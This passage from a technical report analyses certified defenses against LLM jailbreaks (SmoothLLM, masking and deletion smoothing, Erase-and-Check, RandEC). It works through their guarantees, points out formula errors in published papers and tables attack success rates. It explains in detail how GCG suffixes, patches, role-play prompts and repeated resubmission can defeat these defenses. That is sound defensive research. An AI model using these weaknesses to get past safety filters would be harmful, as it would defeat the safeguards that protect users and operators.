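Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on p_A. The second sample has to be separate because the class that wins a small sample may have won partly by luck.

The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. If k of n copies return A, the bound is the value of p_A at which k or more copies would return A with probability α. Over repeated samples, the true p_A falls below the bound at most a fraction α of the time. When all n copies return A, the bound is α^(1/n). The table applies this formula with α = 0.001, the value Cohen and colleagues used.

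| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

The jailbreak defenses above usually use ten copies, which certify almost nothing at this confidence level even if they all agree. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.74 for a unanimous vote and 0.61 for nine votes out of ten. For eight out of ten, it falls just below 1/2, so the vote certifies nothing.

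The procedure abstains when the bound is 1/2 or less. Cohen and colleagues also have a procedure that needs less computation and returns an answer without a radius. It abstains if the counts for the two leading classes could plausibly have come from a fair coin. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. At α = 0.001, it would abstain on every vote with ten copies, even a unanimous one, because ten flips of a fair coin all match about 0.2% of the time, which is above the 0.1% threshold.

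A chatbot that abstains must still return something, and the natural choice is a refusal. Abstention then works like a higher threshold. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the defense would answer only if at least 67 copies got an answer, equivalent to setting γ = 0.66. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to even, but a jailbreaker gains nothing from this if abstaining means refusing.

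### The cost in 2026

Certification still takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives 2,000 runs of the model per input as typical, 200 times as many as a ten-copy vote. It proposes replacing the certificate with a check that needs far fewer runs and is calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet at a small radius (0.14), full smoothing certified 70% of pictures with 2,000 runs each. The check approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label.

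The check that needs less compute gives a weaker guarantee. Full smoothing bounds the chance of a false certificate for each input separately, while this check bounds the rate of false approvals averaged over inputs, at 5% in this test. This bound relies on the inputs, before any attack, resembling the calibration sample. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot picks the underlying request deliberately, so calibration on ordinary traffic may not cover it.

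*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with an analytic calculation, which cuts computation nearly tenfold on two image benchmarks. *LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses image models whose design gives a deterministic guarantee. The paper argues against smoothing on the grounds that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses.

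### Masking words instead of adding noise

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to text, because words are not numbers. RESTA adds it to the embeddings instead, so the theorem applies to small changes in the embeddings. But Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, note that such certificates typically do not cover even one inserted, deleted or replaced word.

Hiding parts of the input works better. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k randomly chosen positions out of d and blank out the rest. If the attacker has changed ρ positions, a copy contains at least one of them with probability

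Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

The proof uses the same random choice of positions for the original and the attacked input. The two copies are identical, and get the same label, unless the choice includes a changed position. This happens with probability at most Δ, so the attack can raise or lower any label's share by at most Δ. The winner, with share p_A, is safe if p_A − Δ > 1/2, or if its lead over every other label exceeds 2Δ. With two labels, these conditions are the same.

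Levine and Feizi tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When they kept 45 pixels, they certified more than half of the test images against any change to eight pixels. For an attack of that size, Δ is about 0.38, so the winning digit needs more than 88% of the vote.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied the idea to words. Their method, RanMASK, replaces random words with a mask symbol and, when certifying, takes a majority vote over 5,000 masked copies. With 90% of the words masked, it certified over half of a set of news items against any change to five words and still identified the topic of 91% of the items. Masking reduced accuracy more on movie reviews, because their sentiment often depends on one or two words. Certifying reviews against changes to two words required masking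 at least 70% of the text, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 83%.

Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the probability that a copy gets the right label given that it includes a changed position. The resulting bound is valid if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker picks, and they substitute the average p_A. If a review's label depends on the word "love", copies that keep the word are more likely than average to get the right label. β is then higher than p_A for an attack on that word, so the substitution overstates the robustness. For a 44-word text with four words kept and five changed, their condition requires about 83% of the vote, while the bound without β requires 89%.

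Masking certificates cover replaced words but not added ones, which matters because suffix attacks add words. Huang and colleagues delete words instead of masking them, so texts of different lengths can produce the same copy, and their certificates cover insertions, deletions and replacements. Their method deletes more from longer texts, which can usually lose more words without harm. They report that it enlarged the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies that number by roughly the vocabulary size times the text length, so a few more edits can account for the increase.

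Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use masking to defend against jailbreaks. They leave the system prompt and chat template intact, hide a random part of the user's text, and take a majority vote between two labels, refusal and compliance. They also train the model on masked prompts, because an ordinary model handles such prompts badly. The system abstains if the Clopper–Pearson bound is too low. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

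Their printed certificate appears to contain an error. It requires p_A − p_B to exceed 1 − 2P₀, where P₀ = 1 − Δ is the chance that a copy misses every changed token. Levine and Feizi's proof requires the gap to exceed 2Δ, which equals 2 − 2P₀. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each copy keeps five, and the attacker changes one. Then P₀ is 1/2, and a 60–40 vote for refusal passes the printed condition. But the changed token appears in half the copies, and if the refusals depended on it, their share could fall from 60% to 10%. An error in the formula would affect the certified radii but not the measured attack success rate.

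### Counting the votes an attack can reach

The same argument works without probabilities if the defense runs every possible copy. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, consider an attacker who can alter one small square of a picture, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Each member of the vote sees only one vertical strip of the picture. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and each strip is four pixels wide, a square five pixels wide overlaps 8 of the 32 possible strips.

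Each vote an attack flips takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up, so the lead can shrink by two. Eight flipped votes can remove a lead of 16, but any larger lead survives. In general, if an attack can reach at most a share Δ of the members, a vote gap above 2Δ survives. The system counts every strip, so there is no sampling error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of pictures against squares five pixels wide, with 83.8% accuracy without an attack.

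The guarantee depends only on how many members an attack can affect, so the members don't have to be copies of the input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), for example, divides the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, so inserting one malicious training example changes at most one vote.

If a harmful request has a per-copy failure rate of p before an attack, an attack within the assumed limit can raise it to at most p + Δ. The defended system then fails with probability at most D(p + Δ) for any voting threshold, not only a majority. With ten copies, p = 0.05 and Δ = 0.25, the bound is 4.7% under the majority rule and 0.0006% under a veto. With Δ = 0.65, the majority bound rises to 85%, which is almost useless, while the veto bound is still only 2.8%. An operator could estimate p in advance for a list of known harmful requests, using thousands of copies,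 and then run only ten copies per prompt in service.

Suppose a defense against adversarial suffixes randomly deletes each token with probability 0.9, and the model refuses 95% of the copies of the bare request. A 20-token suffix disappears completely from 12% of copies, so the model refuses at least 11.5% of all copies, whatever the suffix contains. A majority vote needs refusals on more than half the copies, which this reasoning guarantees only for suffixes of up to six tokens. A veto, where one refusal is enough, would fail at most 0.2% of the time over 50 copies. The 95% refusal rate is the weak assumption, because deleting nine tokens in ten leaves only one or two words of a short request. A model that refuses on so little evidence would probably refuse many harmless prompts too.

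### Conditions that jailbreak defenses often fail to meet

All these guarantees require a limit on how much of the input the attacker can change. Even if a masked copy keeps only one random position, the probability that it includes attack text equals the attacker's share of the prompt, so Δ cannot be smaller than that share. Once the share reaches half, masking cannot certify a majority vote. The suffix alone made up about 57% of Robey and colleagues' average GCG prompt for Llama 2, and a fluent attack may rewrite every word of the prompt.

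The theorem also applies to votes over a fixed set of labels, while a chatbot produces open-ended text. A judge can label each response as harmful or harmless, but the certificate then covers the judge's label, which may be wrong. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second language model to sort answers into classes such as harmful and harmless, and adjusts the certified radius for that model's error rate. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls it challenging to certify the whole process of generating text and following instructions.

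Finally, the members must all draw their random alterations from the same distribution, and the attacker must not be able to predict or steer them. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow the attacker to know everything about the model, but they draw fresh noise for every query after the attacker has chosen the input. SemanticSmooth breaks this condition because a trained network selects the rewrites based on the prompt, so an attack can influence them. Huang and colleagues needed a new proof even to let the deletion rate depend on the input's length. The bound does not cover a member that receives the prompt without noise.

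SmoothLLM applies the same random character-swap procedure to every copy, but this does not make the copies of different prompts overlap. Swaps preserve length, so a prompt with an added suffix can never produce the same copy as the bare request. There is usually no overlap even with a prompt of equal length that has harmless filler in place of the suffix. At q = 10%, the defense redraws about 16 characters in each copy, so two copies can match only if the original prompts differ in at most 32 places, and a typical suffix differs from the filler in many more. The smoothing theorem therefore gives SmoothLLM no guarantee against these suffixes, however many copies it runs, and SmoothLLM's own certificate depends on an assumption about how character changes break the suffixes.

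## What the jailbreak certificates assume

SmoothLLM has a certificate of its own, which works differently from the smoothing theorem. Robey and colleagues assume that changing enough characters always breaks the attack, and then calculate how often the vote comes out safe. The calculation has four premises:

1. The prompt is a harmful request followed by an attack suffix.
2. The attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change, and succeeds if fewer than k change. Robey and colleagues call such a suffix *k-unstable*.
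3. Edits to the request have no effect on whether the attack works.
4. The defense draws the edits independently for each copy.

Independence is the assumption most likely to hold, because the defense draws the edits itself. Under independence, the binomial formula applies again, so if each copy is safe with probability α, the majority vote stops the attack with probability 1 − D(1 − α).

The other three are claims about the attack. The suffix premise excludes fluent jailbreaks. The premise about the request enters in the proof, which counts only changes to the suffix, and is not in the definition. In the average GCG prompt for Llama 2, about seven of the 16 characters redrawn at q = 10% fall in the request. Those edits might break the attack, or they might garble a word such as "bomb" that would have prompted a refusal, so the direction of the error is unclear.

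Read literally, k-instability is a very strong condition, because it requires every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length that differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. GCG makes random choices as it searches, so two runs on the same request could easily produce such a pair. The certificate still holds in practice, because random edits almost never turn one working suffix into another. It requires only that random edits nearly always fail, a weaker condition that later work adopted.

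### How this differs from smoothing theory

The smoothing theorem covers every sufficiently small change to an input, whatever attack produced it. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes a property of one attack and applies only to the vote on that attack. If an attacker finds a sturdier suffix, with a larger k, α changes and the guarantee may become useless.

The operator also cannot determine k from an incoming prompt. To promise protection against all suffixes, the operator would have to know that no working suffix has a k above some limit, and SmoothLLM's alphabet allows 100^96 suffixes of 96 characters. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one and reasonably use the result mainly to choose N and q. The result is a model of how the defense behaves, and they also call it a "guarantee", which is too strong unless the condition is stated with it.

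Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) stay closer to smoothing theory in *CluCERT*. They smooth a language model over altered copies of its input and tighten the certified bounds by removing the noisiest copies with a semantic clustering filter. They test the method on both jailbreak defense and ordinary tasks.

### Deriving α for swaps

Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S are in the suffix. Swapping redraws M characters, where M is qm rounded down. The defense picks the M positions at random without replacement, so the number X that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, the law for drawing colored balls from an urn without putting them back:

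Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The first factor counts the ways to choose i positions in the suffix, the second counts the ways to choose the rest in the request, and the denominator counts all choices. A redrawn character can happen to match the original. With an alphabet of v characters this has probability 1/v, or 1% for the 100 characters that SmoothLLM uses. If B(i) is the chance that at least k of i redrawn characters really change, then

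α = Pr[X = k] · B(k) + Pr[X = k + 1] · B(k + 1) + ...

and the sum runs up to the smaller of M and m_S.

Robey and colleagues plot the result for k = 2, 5 and 8. The table, calculated for this report, applies the formula to their average Llama 2 prompt (168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix) with ten copies and the majority rule.

| k | α at q = 5% | Attack succeeds | α at q = 10% | Attack succeeds |
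|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.987 | about 0% | over 0.999 | about 0% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 34% | 0.992 | about 0% |
| 8 | 0.009 | about 100% | 0.79 | 0.7% |

The result is very sensitive to k. At q = 5% the defense redraws only eight characters, so an 8-unstable suffix fails only if all eight land in the suffix and all eight change. If M is smaller than k, α is zero and extra copies don't help. A veto would fix the middle case, where α = 0.51, because the suffix would survive in all ten copies only 0.07% of the time. It would still let the 8-unstable suffix through 91% of the time.

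Robey and colleagues also derive α for patches, but not for insertions, which change the length of the suffix, because their measure of distance applies only to strings of equal length. A 16-character patch can start at 153 positions in the average Llama 2 prompt, and 57 of those miss the suffix completely. Even for k = 2, α is therefore only about 0.62, and a ten-copy majority vote fails 13% of the time. For k = 8, α is 0.58, so the sturdiness of the suffix hardly matters. A patched copy usually fails because the patch missed the suffix. This fits the two-copy experiments, where patches gave much weaker protection than swaps.

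The same experiments suggest that real suffixes are harder to disrupt than the plotted values of k imply. For Vicuna, the average prompt had 179 characters and the average suffix 106, so q = 10% redraws 17 characters. If every suffix were 8-unstable, one copy would be jailbroken about 10% of the time, and two copies would both be jailbroken about 1% of the time. The measured ASR with two copies was 13.9%. Breaking ties at random would raise the predicted ASR only to 10%. This calculation ignores variation in prompt length, but many of the Vicuna suffixes probably still worked after eight or more changes.

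### An error in the printed formula

The formula above differs slightly from the one Robey and colleagues print. In the 2024 revision, the first factor is C(M, i), but it should be C(m_S, i). The mistake comes from a lemma in the appendix, which gives the number of ways to select the i suffix positions as C(M, i). The defense selects them from the m_S positions in the suffix, not from the M redrawn positions.

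The difference shows in a small example where a ten-character prompt includes a five-character suffix, two characters are redrawn, k = 1, and accidental matches are ignored. The attack survives only if both redrawn characters fall in the request, which happens in 10 of the 45 possible choices, so α is 35/45, or 0.78. The printed formula gives (2 · 5 + 1 · 1)/45 = 11/45, or 0.24. Its probabilities for zero, one and two hits add up to 21/45 instead of 1.

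The printed formula fails for prompts of realistic length. With the average Llama 2 prompt and q = 10%, its terms add up to less than 0.00002, so α would be practically zero for every k and the defense would almost never work. Yet Robey and colleagues describe charts that show high success probabilities at modest values of N and q. Those charts cannot have come from the printed formula, so the error is probably confined to the text and the proof.

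Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeats both the formula, with its incorrect factor, and the lemma. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the correct factor in their version but don't mention the change. Anyone who copies the original formula into code will get a certificate that is far too pessimistic.

### Allowing some edited attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra object to the premise of k-instability. If it held, attack success should drop to zero once enough characters change, but in their tests it declined gradually. An exponential curve fitted the decline well for every combination of model, attack and edit type (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

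They therefore replace the premise with a probabilistic one. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if

Pr[copy still jailbreaks the model | at least k suffix characters changed] ≤ ε.

The probability is over the random edits that the defense makes. Setting ε = 0 essentially restores the old assumption that enough changes always break the attack. The new definition says nothing about what happens below k changes, so the simplest bound counts all those copies as failures:

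α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

This bound is cautious, because even one or two edits sometimes break a suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tighter version gives partial credit for them, using the measured success rate after i edits, ASR(i):

α ≥ (1 − ASR(0)) · Pr[X = 0] + ... + (1 − ASR(k − 1)) · Pr[X = k − 1] + (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

Both versions count every redrawn character as changed, even when the redraw happens to return the original character. In the example below, this inflates α by only about 0.2 percentage points.

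Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through the case of an organization that runs Llama 2 and wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks, so it accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps, 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, falls below 0.05 at k = 5.49, so the organization sets k = 6. Its prompts have 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, and it redraws q = 10% of the characters, or 24. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough.

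The calculation can be taken further. On average, about ten of the 24 redrawn characters land in the suffix, and at least six do 97.8% of the time. The simple bound is therefore α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.93. Ten copies would then stop the attack 99.998% of the time, far above the target, and two copies would stop it 99.5% of the time. If the premise holds, the vote adds very little, and the certificate depends almost entirely on the claim that ε is 0.05.

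The claim depends on the type of edit as well as on the attack. For patches, the fitted GCG curve on Llama 2 is 0.165·e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427. It falls below 0.05 only at k = 28, but a patch in this example covers 24 characters, so no certificate with ε = 0.05 is possible. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use k = 10 and ε = 0.10 for patches. No amount of editing would be enough for an ε below the curve's floor of 0.0427. PAIR generally has a higher floor, so its ε has to be larger.

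Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curves may not hold for other attacks or for other models, including larger ones. They also assume that the attacker cannot see the random edits or adapt the suffix to them.

### Why an average does not certify a single prompt

The definition of (k, ε)-instability applies to a single suffix, but the fitted curves average over a collection of prompts. As with any attack success rate, the average doesn't show how the failures are distributed across prompts, and voting does little against a few attacks that usually survive perturbation.

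Suppose that one prompt in 15 has ε = 0.75 and the others have ε = 0, so the average is 0.05. In the worked case, each copy of a prompt with ε = 0.75 could then jailbreak the model about 76% of the time, and a ten-copy majority vote would fail on that prompt 93% of the time. The failure rate over the whole collection would be 6.2%, so the organization would miss its 95% target even on average, despite having a certificate for 99.998%. An attacker can also reuse whichever prompts work.

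The averages also include attacks that never worked. The swap curve starts at about 0.31 with no edits, so roughly 69% of the prompts failed unedited. After six edits the curve falls to 0.044. If the failed attacks stayed failures, an attack that worked unedited survived six edits about 14% of the time, nearly three times the chosen ε. To bring that figure down to 5%, the organization would have to set k = 13, and 24 random edits put 13 or more in the suffix only 14% of the time.

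For patches, this dilution undermines the certificate altogether. In the 240-character prompt, a patch can start at 217 positions, and 117 of them miss the suffix. The tighter bound assigns those copies a 79% chance of being safe, because the fitted attack success rate at zero edits is 21%. But a suffix that works on the unedited prompt will generally still work when the patch misses it. With k = 10 and ε = 0.10, the bound gives an α of 0.84 and a ten-copy defense success rate of 99.8%. For a working attack, only 100 of the 217 positions touch the suffix, so α is at most 0.46 and the vote fails at least 48% of the time, unless edits to the request happen to break the attack.

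(The appendix also says that there are two patch positions for each size of partial overlap. There is only one, since the suffix comes last and a patch cannot run past the end of the prompt. The figures here use the correct count.)

A sounder version would estimate ε separately for each prompt, by running many edited copies of it and taking a lower confidence bound on the share that are safe, as Cohen and colleagues do for images. That would certify the vote on attacks the operator already has, but not on the next suffix an attacker finds.

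### A certificate that needs one cleaned copy

Erase-and-Check, the veto defense that Ji and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used for comparison, has a certificate that assumes nothing about how fragile the attack is. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built the defense around a safety filter, a model that labels a text as harmful or safe. If the defense erases at most d tokens, the filter checks d + 1 texts: the prompt as received and the versions with 1, 2, ..., d tokens missing from the end. The defense rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

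Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request. At some point the procedure erases exactly the suffix and passes the bare request to the filter. If the filter flags the bare request, the defense rejects the whole prompt. The defense is therefore at least as likely to reject the prompt as the filter is to flag the bare request.

The proof does not depend on the content of the suffix, so it covers gibberish, fluent text and suffixes that an attacker optimized with full knowledge of the defense. The filter can be wrong about every other text, and it can be random. Unlike the (k, ε) certificate, the inequality also holds for each prompt separately, before any averaging.

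An operator can measure the guarantee without running any attacks, by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues did this with AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, caught 92% of the 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 requests held back for testing. These are also the certified detection rates when any suffix of up to d tokens is added to the requests. A perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% (at 95% confidence). The training requests also came from the same collection, so the filter may do worse on other kinds of requests.

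The proof depends on erasing every possible suffix length, which ensures that one member is a copy without the suffix, and on the veto rule, which rejects the prompt if any member is flagged. SmoothLLM does neither under its default settings. It alters characters but removes none, so its copies still contain most of the suffix, and a single refusal among ten copies is outvoted.

The guarantee holds only if one of the texts the filter checks is the harmful request with all attack tokens removed. If the suffix has d + 1 tokens, every text checked still contains at least one of them. A role-play prompt that builds the request into its story may contain no bare request that erasing tokens could isolate. The certificate therefore does not explain why Erase-and-Check did so well against PAIR in Lin and colleagues' test.

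### Why a majority vote would destroy the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also work out what would happen if the defense took a majority vote over the same d + 1 texts. With d = 20 and a ten-token suffix, there are 21 texts. Ten contain some attack text, and in the worst case the filter labels all of them safe. The other 11 are the bare request and ten shortened versions of it. A majority needs 11 flags, so the filter would have to flag all 11, including the request with its last ten tokens missing.

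One more token in the suffix makes a guaranteed majority impossible. In general, if the filter flags s of the texts when there is no attack, the longest suffix that the vote could certify is at most

min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋) tokens.

This is an upper limit, and the true figure is often lower. The AdvBench requests average only 16 tokens, so removing ten tokens leaves a fragment. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, "Provide detailed instructions on making a" begins a request for bomb-making instructions, but it could also begin a request for a cake recipe, so a sensible filter should not flag it.

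Kumar and colleagues set up their filters to pass such fragments. They tell Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request is too short and incomplete, and they train DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labeled as safe. This works well for a veto, where one correct flag is enough and every false one does harm, but it would badly weaken a majority vote, which needs flags on fragments too. Even the majority vote's best-case limit, which they calculated for 50 harmful requests, fell well below the veto's certified detection rate at suffix lengths of practical interest.

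The comparison applies to this particular set of texts. A majority vote can still have a guarantee if the attack reaches few enough of the copies, as the masking and deletion certificates show. Here, a 20-token suffix leaves attack text in 20 of the 21 texts, and only a veto can make use of the remaining one.

### The cost in checks and false alarms

Erase-and-Check runs the filter d + 1 times to protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, so doubling the certified length roughly doubles the work. The number of checks grows much faster if the attacker can insert a block of text anywhere in the prompt, because the procedure then has to try erasing every contiguous block of up to d tokens. For a 16-token request with a 20-token insertion, that takes about 530 checks, compared with 21 for a suffix. If the attacker can insert several blocks, the number of checks for each block multiplies.

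The most general version covers attack tokens scattered through the request, and it has to check the prompt with every possible subset of up to d tokens erased. Six tokens scattered through a 16-token request require about 110,000 checks. On harmless prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt when it erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens this way, so an operator may decide that the block version is enough.

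Each check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt. In the suffix version, the defense passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT, for d up to 30. With Llama 2, accuracy fell faster in the block version because the filter had more texts to check. With DistilBERT, it stayed at 98.3%, or two mistakes in 120 prompts.

These false-alarm rates are much lower than the 25.2% that Ji and colleagues measured with Llama 2. The test prompts may explain much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write "safe and useful" prompts and got questions such as how solar energy works or what Marie Curie achieved. Few users' prompts are that easy to distinguish from harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues' instruction to pass incomplete text probably also helped. The certificate covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't limit false alarms, and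 an operator has to measure them on realistic traffic.

### Checking only a random sample

RandEC, a randomized version of Erase-and-Check, reduces computation by running the filter on the original prompt and only a random sample of the shortened ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that the certificate no longer holds for RandEC, because the sample may leave out the shortened prompt that the filter would have flagged.

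They tested RandEC with DistilBERT and d = 20, using a version of GCG adapted to fool the filter. When RandEC checked only the original prompt, it missed every attack with a 20-token suffix. When it also checked six of the 20 shortened prompts (30%), it detected more than 90% of attacks, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

The sample includes the exact cleaned copy only 30% of the time, so most of those detections must have come from other copies. If the filter would flag j of the 20 shortened prompts, a random six miss all of them with probability C(20 − j, 6)/C(20, 6), which is 13% for j = 5 and 8% for j = 6. Detection above 90% therefore suggests that the filter would typically flag around six of the 20. For a 20-token suffix, all but one of these still contained part of the attack text, which evidently stopped working without its end.

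RandEC's good result therefore depends on the same fragility as SmoothLLM's. The attack in this test optimized the suffix as a whole and did not reward suffixes that keep working when cut short. If an attacker found one that did, the filter could detect it only in the cleaned copy. Because RandEC picks its sample without regard to the prompt, it would still guarantee a chance of detection of at least 30% of the filter's detection rate on the bare request. But even with a perfect filter, such a prompt would have a 70% chance of getting through on each attempt. If RandEC draws a new sample every time, an attacker who submits the prompt three times would succeed at least once with probability 97%.

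## When one copy is left unperturbed

Kumar and colleagues' defenses, Erase-and-Check and RandEC, run a safety filter on the prompt as received and on shortened versions of it. The prompt as received is an *unperturbed copy*, which contains the whole attack. The version with exactly the attack text removed is a *cleaned copy*, which contains only the harmful request.

An unperturbed copy is easy to confuse with a cleaned copy, which has the attack text erased, because neither has any random edits. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will usually refuse a cleaned copy, which gives the defender a vote. But an unperturbed copy usually gives the attacker a vote, because attackers use prompts that work on the bare model. An operator can add an unperturbed copy at any time, while making a cleaned copy is harder because the operator doesn't know where the attack text begins and has to try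 many erasures.

### One vote among ten

Suppose a defense with N = 10 copies replaces one perturbed copy with the original prompt, and the original always jailbreaks the model. A jailbroken verdict normally requires ⌊γN⌋ + 1 jailbroken copies. Because the original already counts as one, the verdict now requires only ⌊γN⌋ of the other N − 1.

The table shows the chance of a harmful output when each perturbed copy fails with probability p = 0.3. The last column replaces the same copy with a cleaned one that the model always refuses. The figures are calculated, not measured.

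| Rule (N = 10, p = 0.3) | All perturbed | One unperturbed | One cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (γ = 1/2) | 4.7% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Threshold γ = 0.7 | 0.16% | 0.43% | 0.04% |
| Veto (γ = 0.9) | 0.0006% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Return one member's response, drawn at random | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Always return this copy's response | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Under the majority rule, leaving one copy unperturbed doubles the failure rate. With an even number of copies, this has the same effect as dropping that copy, because a majority vote over the nine perturbed copies also fails when at least five of them are jailbroken. Adding the original as an eleventh member is worse, because a majority is then six votes and the original already counts as one. The attack therefore succeeds if at least five of the ten perturbed copies are jailbroken, which happens 15% of the time.

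An unperturbed copy hardly weakens the veto rule. One refusal from any other member is still enough to reject the prompt, so the vote works as if the unperturbed copy were absent. This is why Erase-and-Check can include the original prompt without weakening its certificate. A cleaned copy is enough to reject the prompt under a veto, but it only halves the failure rate under the majority rule.

If the system picks one of the ten responses at random, the unperturbed copy contributes 10 percentage points to the attack's chance of success. If the system always returns the response to the original prompt, the other nine copies have no effect and the attack always succeeds.

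If one of two copies is left unperturbed, the veto's failure rate rises from p² to p, or from 9% to 30% in this example, which is no better than with a single perturbed copy. Robey and colleagues perturb both copies in their two-copy version, although their statement that it requires one extra query might suggest that one copy is the original prompt. An appendix states that the model never receives the unperturbed prompt.

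Letting the unperturbed copy vote reduces wrong refusals only slightly. If the model wrongly refuses each perturbed copy of a harmless prompt 10% of the time and never refuses the original, leaving one copy unperturbed lowers the majority rule's wrong refusals from 0.16% to 0.09%, and the veto's from 65% to 61%. Designers mainly want the unperturbed copy for its response, since an answer to the original question is better than an answer to a question full of typos. They want to return that answer without letting attacks through.

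### A noiseless member in smoothing theory

Randomized smoothing certificates rely on the overlap between the noisy versions of the original prompt and those of the attacked prompt. Without noise, an ensemble member has no such overlap because the two prompts are different, so even the smallest attack can completely change its vote.

The cost to a majority certificate is easy to derive. Let the noiseless member have a share w of the total voting weight, and let s be the share of the noisy members that the certificate guarantees to be safe after the attack. In the worst case the noiseless member votes for the attacker, so the safe side has at least (1 − w)·s of the weight. A majority requires this to exceed 1/2, which gives

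s > 1 / (2(1 − w)).

With ten equal members, w is 0.1 and the noisy members need a guaranteed safe share above 0.556 instead of 0.5. With three members they need more than 0.75. With two they would need more than 1, so no certificate is possible. (SmoothLLM's two-copy version keeps some protection only because it counts a tie as safe.)

For images with Gaussian noise, the requirement shrinks the certified radius from σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to

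σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − w)))).

With σ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the radius for a vote of 0.9 to 0.1 falls from 0.64 to 0.57, a loss of about a tenth. For a vote of 0.6 to 0.4, it falls from 0.13 to 0.06, a loss of more than half. An unperturbed member therefore removes a larger share of the radius when the vote is close.

A higher threshold allows more weight on the noiseless member. If the vote is jailbroken only when the jailbroken share exceeds γ, the condition becomes s ≥ (1 − γ)/(1 − w). For a ten-member veto, the bound is 1/9, or one safe vote among the nine noisy members.

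The same adjustment applies to a finite vote. In the earlier example with p = 0.05 and Δ = 0.25, leaving one of the ten copies unperturbed raises the bound on the majority vote's failure rate from 4.7% to 9.9%.

### SmoothLLM's tilted variant

Robey and colleagues propose a variant of SmoothLLM that returns the response to the original prompt. They introduce it as an "empirical trick" for recovering the accuracy that SmoothLLM loses on ordinary tasks, and in an appendix they call it TiltedSmoothLLM. It changes the procedure in two ways:

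1. It sets γ to (N − 1)/N, so V = 1 only if every copy is jailbroken.
2. If V = 0, it returns LLM(P), the model's response to the unperturbed prompt.

As printed, the variant gives no protection. A fragile GCG suffix can work on the bare model but break when the prompt is edited. The model then refuses all ten copies, and the vote comes out safe. The defense next sends the model the original prompt, with the suffix intact, and returns the harmful answer. If instead all ten copies are jailbroken, V = 1 and the defense returns one of their harmful responses, as the standard version does.

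More generally, if the original prompt jailbreaks the model with probability u, the printed rule fails with probability

p^N + (1 − p^N) · u,

which is never below u. The variant's attack success rate (ASR) should therefore be at least as high as that of the undefended model, apart from random variation between runs.

The published results are very different from this. The table gives the ASRs that Robey and colleagues report on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, with ten copies and q = 5%.

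| Attack | Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Tilted variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 2% |
| GCG | GPT-4 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 43% |
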